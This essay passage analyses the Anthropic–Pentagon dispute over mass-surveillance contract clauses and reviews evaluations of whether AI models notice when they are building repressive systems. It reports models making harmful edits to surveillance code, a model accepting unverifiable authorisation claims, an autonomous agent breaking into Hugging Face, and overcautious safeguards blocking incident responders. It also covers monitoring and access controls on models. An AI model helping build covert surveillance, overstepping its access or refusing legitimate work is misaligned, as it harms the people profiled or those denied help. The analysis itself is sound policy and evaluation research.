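The second case is the most worrying. A search for a few foreigners can leave the government with profiles of thousands of Americans, just as the FBI's search for two bank robbers left it with nearly 150,000 phone numbers. The word "intentionally" describes the purpose of a search, but the capacity for abuse depends on what the search produces and who keeps it. A clause against building or storing profiles of Americans who aren't under investigation would cover this case regardless of the analyst's intent. In the fourth case, the Pentagon should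 treat the data as identifiable, since a few locations and times are usually enough to identify someone.

The amendment also begins with the words "consistent with applicable laws". EFF objects that the government has long interpreted those laws loosely enough to permit mass surveillance, and has fought to keep courts from ruling on it. The NSA's telephone programme is an example. A secret court approved it in 2006, and other judges rejected its legal basis only years later. A supplier bound to "all lawful purposes" in 2010 would have had no contractual ground for refusing to help with the programme.

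The people who negotiated these deals disagree about the law. Amodei says agencies may buy Americans' data without a warrant. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the military may use public information only for authorised national security missions. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* quotes Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, as saying that the Pentagon has "no legal authority" to analyse bulk data from brokers. If Mulligan is right, Anthropic's clause would not have taken away any power the Pentagon legally had. When asked, Altman said he was worried about a later dispute over what was legal.

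The wording of Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance also has problems. Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, supports the company's lawsuit but points out that "mass surveillance" has no settled meaning in American law. Filming everyone who approaches the Pentagon is legal but arguably mass surveillance, and studying vaccination patterns might also count. Wittes suggests that Anthropic limit the ban to covert gathering of bulk data on Americans, extend it beyond communications, and let Claude analyse whatever the government has lawfully acquired.

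The first two changes would make the ban clearer, but the third would remove much of its value. An official can buy a location database without a model's help. The model makes a difference afterwards, when it turns the records into profiles. A better rule might allow statistics about groups, which would permit the vaccination study, and forbid profiles of individual Americans unless the analyst has a specific reason to look at that person.

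### Who should set the limits

The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can vote out a company's management. One supplier may refuse to help with surveillance, and a later one may refuse to help defend an ally it dislikes. Uncertainty about what a supplier will allow is also a military risk. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of the exclusions. No commander would want to depend on that call during an attack. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a company may decline the Pentagon's business but can't be a critical supplier while keeping control over lawful military uses.

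Anthropic's best argument is that legislators never decided to allow the surveillance that AI now makes possible. They wrote the rules on public and purchased data when such records were scattered and expensive to combine. "To the extent that such surveillance is currently legal," Amodei wrote, "this is only because the law has not yet caught up". Where Congress hasn't considered a use, the "any lawful use" clause therefore leaves the decision to the department that wants to use the model.

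Some observers see merit on both sides. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Axios that neither the Pentagon nor a company should write these rules. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, thought that existing policy was sufficient and that the quarrel was mostly about personalities.

The government is right that suppliers shouldn't settle such questions permanently. But when a company declines a use, the government can still buy from someone else or ask Congress for the power to compel the company. Here the Pentagon had another supplier within hours, so Anthropic's refusal did little to prevent surveillance, though it did make the gap in the law public. The Pentagon has a strong case for choosing a different model, but that case doesn't justify barring every military contractor from unrelated business with Anthropic, as Hegseth tried to do.

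### What can limit a general-purpose model

A builder can limit the system around a model, even though it can't remove the model's capacity for abuse. The most useful limit is on the data the model can reach. If an analyst's copy can open only the files of one investigation, it can't profile people who don't appear in them. A separate program should check each request for data against a list of open cases, as in the benefits example, because a model that can reach a database may search it whenever a user asks. The model could still do most of the work the Pentagon wants it for, including summarising reports, translating documents and planning operations.

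A limit on volume makes more sense if it counts the Americans whose records the model opens rather than the number of requests. A cap on requests would obstruct an analyst who has a million foreign documents to translate, but it would still allow a single request to search the whole country's location data for everyone who attended two protests. If 2,000 analysts could each open the records of 50 Americans a year, they would reach at most 100,000 people, or 0.03 percent of the population. Any larger search would need separate approval.

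The system also has to record each request, the data the model opened and the case the analyst cited to justify it. Classifiers help less than they seem to, because "summarise this person's movements" looks the same whether the person is a foreign spy or an American activist. An operator could also split the profiling of a city into a million harmless-looking requests. Only software that tracks many requests together and can tell whose data they involve is likely to detect this.

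All these controls depend on who can inspect them, and inspection is especially difficult on classified networks. Journalists and outside researchers can't see the logs, and the people in the data will probably never learn that anyone profiled them. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon did with Claude. OpenAI's cleared staff may see more, but they can't publish classified findings, and their employer could lose its contract. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, but after what happened to Anthropic, any supplier would hesitate to do so.

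An overseer with clearance, such as the Pentagon's inspector general or a congressional committee, could hold a copy of the logs that the department can't edit. That would make secret misuse riskier, though a later administration could end the overseer's access or connect the model to more data. A law requiring a warrant before an agency buys or analyses Americans' location and browsing records would be harder to undo. It would apply whichever company supplied the model and narrow what "any lawful use" allows.

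## AI models as builders: whether they notice what a system is for

The Pentagon wanted Claude as a tool for its analysts, but a government can also ask a model to write the software for a benefits check or a camera network. What the finished system can do then depends partly on whether the model notices that a request goes beyond the system's purpose. In 2026 tests, the best models objected to most openly repressive projects. There is much less evidence on how models handle ordinary specifications that include more than the job needs, though such specifications are probably far more common.

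### Newer models on the Dictatorship Eval

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, introduced the main test in *The Dictatorship Eval* in spring 2026. He asks models to do things that would help a government or a company gain undue control over people, such as building a mass surveillance system. Other AI models score each reply out of 5. A score of 4 or more counts as resistance, meaning that the model refused or meaningfully resisted the harmful part.

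By 20 July 2026, the test's public leaderboard covered 20 models and 103 scenarios, which are kept private so that developers can't train on them. *The Alignment Tax*, from the blog Live in the Future, copied the results. The table shows how often an earlier and a later model from the same company resisted.

| Company | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6: 83.5% | Claude Fable 5: 91.3% |
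| OpenAI | GPT-5.4: 75.7% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 85.4% |
| xAI | Grok 4.20: 25.2% | Grok 4.5: 66% |
| DeepSeek | V3.2: 1% | V4 Pro: 11.7% |

All these models took the same test, so the newer ones seem to resist more often. The differences between companies are larger, and nationality alone doesn't explain them, since Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 90.3 percent.

Two levels of the test matter most for builders. In the first, a user makes a series of coding requests, none of them obviously malicious, that become harmful only as they add up. Claude Opus 4.7 resisted in 95 percent of these 21 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 5 in 81 percent, Opus 4.6 in 71 percent, and the Chinese model GLM 5.2 in only one. In the second, a data or configuration file contains the harmful content. Opus 4.8 resisted in half of these 24 scenarios and GLM 5.2 in three. Fable 5 resisted in 43 of the 45 scenarios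 across both levels.

These figures warrant some caution because each level has so few scenarios that one reply changes a score by four or five percentage points. The blog's copy is also contradictory because it lists Llama 4 Maverick at 0 percent overall but 100 percent on direct requests.

A high score doesn't prove good judgement either, because a model that refused every request would score 100 percent. Live in the Future argues that the high scorers are refusing indiscriminately. The leaderboard can't test that claim without a matching set of harmless requests, which would show whether a model can tell a repressive database from an ordinary one.

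### The routine edit

The first round, in March 2026, used 138 scenarios and five models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2. Hall tested them at six levels of difficulty. At the lowest level, the request was explicit. Higher levels used euphemisms, spread the request over a conversation or put it in a document. At the highest level, the model received a code base with a plainly authoritarian purpose and a request to make an innocuous-looking change.

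Claude and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini resisted most of them. Grok complied with half and DeepSeek with nearly 80 percent. But at the highest level, all five models made nearly all the changes.

GPT-5.4 refused to build a facial recognition system for identifying protest organisers, but it fixed a bug in a social credit database, which scores citizens on their behaviour, without asking what the database was for. It also added a rate limit to a system that flagged criticism of government officials. Opus 4.6 added logging to code that gave worse answers to users identified as critics of a company. In one case Opus 4.6 made the requested change but raised a serious concern, and in another it declined to improve code for finding political dissidents and disrupting their activities.

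Part of the large apparent improvement from March to the July leaderboard comes from the test. Opus 4.6, which was tested in both rounds, made almost every change to the repressive code bases in March but resisted in 71 percent of the scenarios with escalating coding requests in July. The model hadn't changed, so the later scenarios probably made the harm easier to recognise. The July figures reported in Live in the Future don't include single edits, so they don't show whether newer models have stopped making them.

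Hall acknowledged several limits. AI models did the scoring, and nobody had yet checked a sample of their scores against human judgement. The test also used the public versions of the models, without operator instructions, so it can't show what officials or company insiders with special access could make a model do.

The scoring also doesn't fully fit a builder's work. A model that fixes the bug and warns the client about the database has done something useful, but it may score too low to count as resisting. The edits also differ in how much they add to what the government can do, since fixing a bug in a working social credit system adds less than writing the system would.

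*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), by other researchers, adapts 96 requests from the test, including twelve about a surveillance state, to study whether models' refusals follow political patterns. Independent testing still depends on very small projects. DystopiaBench, which tests whether models can be led step by step into harmful work, has one maintainer, who sought funding on Manifund partly to repeat its runs.

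### ChatGPT and plain requests for surveillance

The purpose of Hall's repressive code bases is explicit, but many surveillance requests look like ordinary engineering. Hussain and Vincent (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, put 55 such requests to ChatGPT in plain language. They used the free public website between March and May 2026, without logging in, and started a new session for each request. The requests included planning camera networks, writing monitoring software, and inferring private facts about people.

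ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 requests, or 60 percent. It helped with six of the seven about physical infrastructure and all four that combined several kinds of surveillance, but only two of the seven involving automated systems that would act with little human review. Hussain and Vincent found that it treated many requests as routine technical questions, even when they involved covert monitoring or political targets.

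ChatGPT suggested a lawful or less invasive alternative in 25 of the 55 replies (45 percent), counting refusals. Replies that gave the requested help rarely contained one, so ChatGPT seems mostly to have offered a narrower option when it wouldn't build the original system. A good builder would also offer one when willing to do the work, because the client is then about to get a system with more capability than it needs.

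The format of the requests may have made this look worse than it is, because each one asked for a single paragraph or for code, which left little room to discuss another design. One person classified the replies as yes or no, so a general description counted the same as a working program. Two AI models classified the replies separately and agreed with that person between 84.5 and 95.5 percent of the time.

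The 60 percent also isn't an estimate of how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. Hussain and Vincent developed their requests by trial and error to cover many kinds of surveillance, and asked each only once in this part of the study. The website didn't show which model version answered, and OpenAI has released newer models since. Much of the information was probably available elsewhere. Hussain and Vincent argue that ChatGPT still adds risk by gathering it in one place and adapting it to the user's situation, which would matter more to a small agency with few engineers than to an experienced surveillance company. They didn't compare its answers with web search results.

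### What developers ask of their models

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes the values and behaviour it wants the model to have. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands", such as soldiers and officials, that anyone seizing power illegitimately has traditionally needed. Claude should refuse to help with such a seizure, even if Anthropic asks. It should consider whether those gaining power are using a fair process and acting openly, and whether courts, elections or the press can hold them to account. It should also weigh freedom from undue surveillance, among other values.

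The constitution also tells Claude to follow a business customer's unusual instructions if they plausibly have a legitimate reason, even an unstated one. The more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt the customer gets. If a plan seems mistaken, Claude should say so but respect the customer's decision. These norms are for Anthropic's general-access models, so a specialised version for a government may not follow all of them.

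OpenAI reorganised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. It now has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation. A model should serve what people value, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets, and should ordinarily treat their instructions as the clearest signal of that. When instructions don't cover a situation, OpenAI wants models to use judgement.

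Both documents give a model grounds to question a specification, but they also give it grounds to comply. If a benefits ministry asks for "access to the tax records", a model could read this as a clear instruction to build access, or as a loose description of a need that a yes-or-no answer would meet. Following the ministry's intent rather than its wording would favour asking which it meant.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, also includes a measure of part of this behaviour, a score for "undermining liberal democracy". The score covers willing help with coup planning, election tampering and politically motivated government surveillance, and the card credits Hall's test as its inspiration. According to Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, Anthropic uses the test to train its models as well as to evaluate them. If so, a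 better score might partly reflect familiarity with this kind of test. Hall wants more scenarios that stay secret until the evaluation.

In about 4,100 simulated sessions, the system card also reports, Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify more readily than Claude Opus 5, another recent model. This result matters more for government work because a ministry can easily claim legal authority for a database, and a model usually can't check. Free Systems argues that a powerful official or the head of an AI company will always be able to get around a model's guardrails, so society also needs limits outside the model.

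### How far a model should question a client

One view is that a model should build what a lawful client asks for. The model often sees only one file, and the same code can serve a public health office or a secret police force. Hall, who presents both sides, gives the example of an official who asks for help to "streamline content moderation workflows", which could mean ordinary administration or censorship. Elected governments and courts already decide what officials may do, and if models overruled them, a few private companies would in effect set limits on public policy. The Pentagon made the same complaint about Anthropic.

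Mistaken refusals can also do damage. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The company's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their requests contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked them because they couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. The staff used GLM 5.2 on the company's own machines instead, according to Live in the Future.

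Such mistakes would be common even with a fairly accurate model, because repressive software is rare, just as noncitizens are on voter rolls. If one coding task in 10,000 belonged to a repressive system, and a model objected to every such task and to 1 percent of ordinary ones, about 99 of every 100 objections would be wrong. If each objection were a refusal, clients would soon switch to a model that never objected.

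The opposing view is that a model should at least ask what the system is for, point out any capability the purpose doesn't require, and propose a narrower design. The client would still decide, so the model wouldn't be overruling anyone. If the model guessed wrong, the client would only have to give a short answer instead of losing a day's work. In Europe, asking would also help a ministry meet its duty under Article 25.

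Coding agents can often read a whole project, and in Hall's tests the repressive purpose was in the code, so the argument that models lack context is also weaker than it sounds. Hall thinks models should become better at recognizing what they are helping to build, and that laws, contracts and democratic institutions should determine what they do about it.

If a model raises privacy at every edit, clients will learn to skip the warnings, as many people do with cookie notices. Clients can also lie when asked what a system is for, or divide the work among several sessions so that none contains enough to prompt the question. A model should ask when a change affects whom a system covers, what it returns, how long it keeps data or who can query it, but not when a change only corrects the spelling on a form.

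On balance, the case for asking the client is stronger, as long as the model asks rarely and the client can answer quickly. Refusal makes more sense when the code's repressive purpose is plain, as with a program for tracking down dissidents, because no answer from the client would make the work acceptable.

### One request, answered with a question

Suppose a city's transport agency asks a model: "Write a nightly export of all travel-card journeys to the police missing-persons team, so that it can find missing people faster." The agency has 500,000 passengers who each make two journeys a day, and the team handles 300 cases a year.

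A model that just did as it was told would write the export in a few minutes. The police would then receive a million journeys a night, almost all made by people who aren't missing. Anyone with access could track a former partner's journeys or list everyone who got off near a demonstration.

A model that took the other approach would first ask whether the team needs anything except the recent journeys of people reported missing. It would mention in a sentence or two what else the export makes possible, and offer a lookup instead:

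1. An officer enters a case number, and the agency's computer checks that it belongs to an open missing-person case.
2. The computer finds that person's travel card and returns the journeys from the last three days.
3. If anyone uses the card again while the case is open, the officer gets an alert.
4. When the case closes, the alerts stop and the officer can no longer see the journeys.

At two journeys a day, the lookups would return about 1,800 past journeys a year, plus any new ones that set off alerts. The design would also do the job better, because alerts arrive within minutes, while a nightly export can be almost a day late. The model could write the lookup straight away and leave the export until the agency replied, so asking wouldn't delay the work.

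The agency might have a good answer. For instance, its old ticketing system may be unable to handle searches during the day, so somebody has to copy the data every night. The agency could then keep the copy on its own server, with the same check on case numbers, and the police would still receive only the journeys they asked for.

Some risk would remain in any version. A violent partner could report someone missing in order to find them. Software can't check that the person is safe, so officers would have to do that themselves, without passing on the location.

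If the agency still insisted on the full export and had a lawful reason, the model could build it and record in the project's documentation what the export can do beyond finding missing people. An auditor who read it later would learn that the agency knew about the extra capability and turned down a narrower design.
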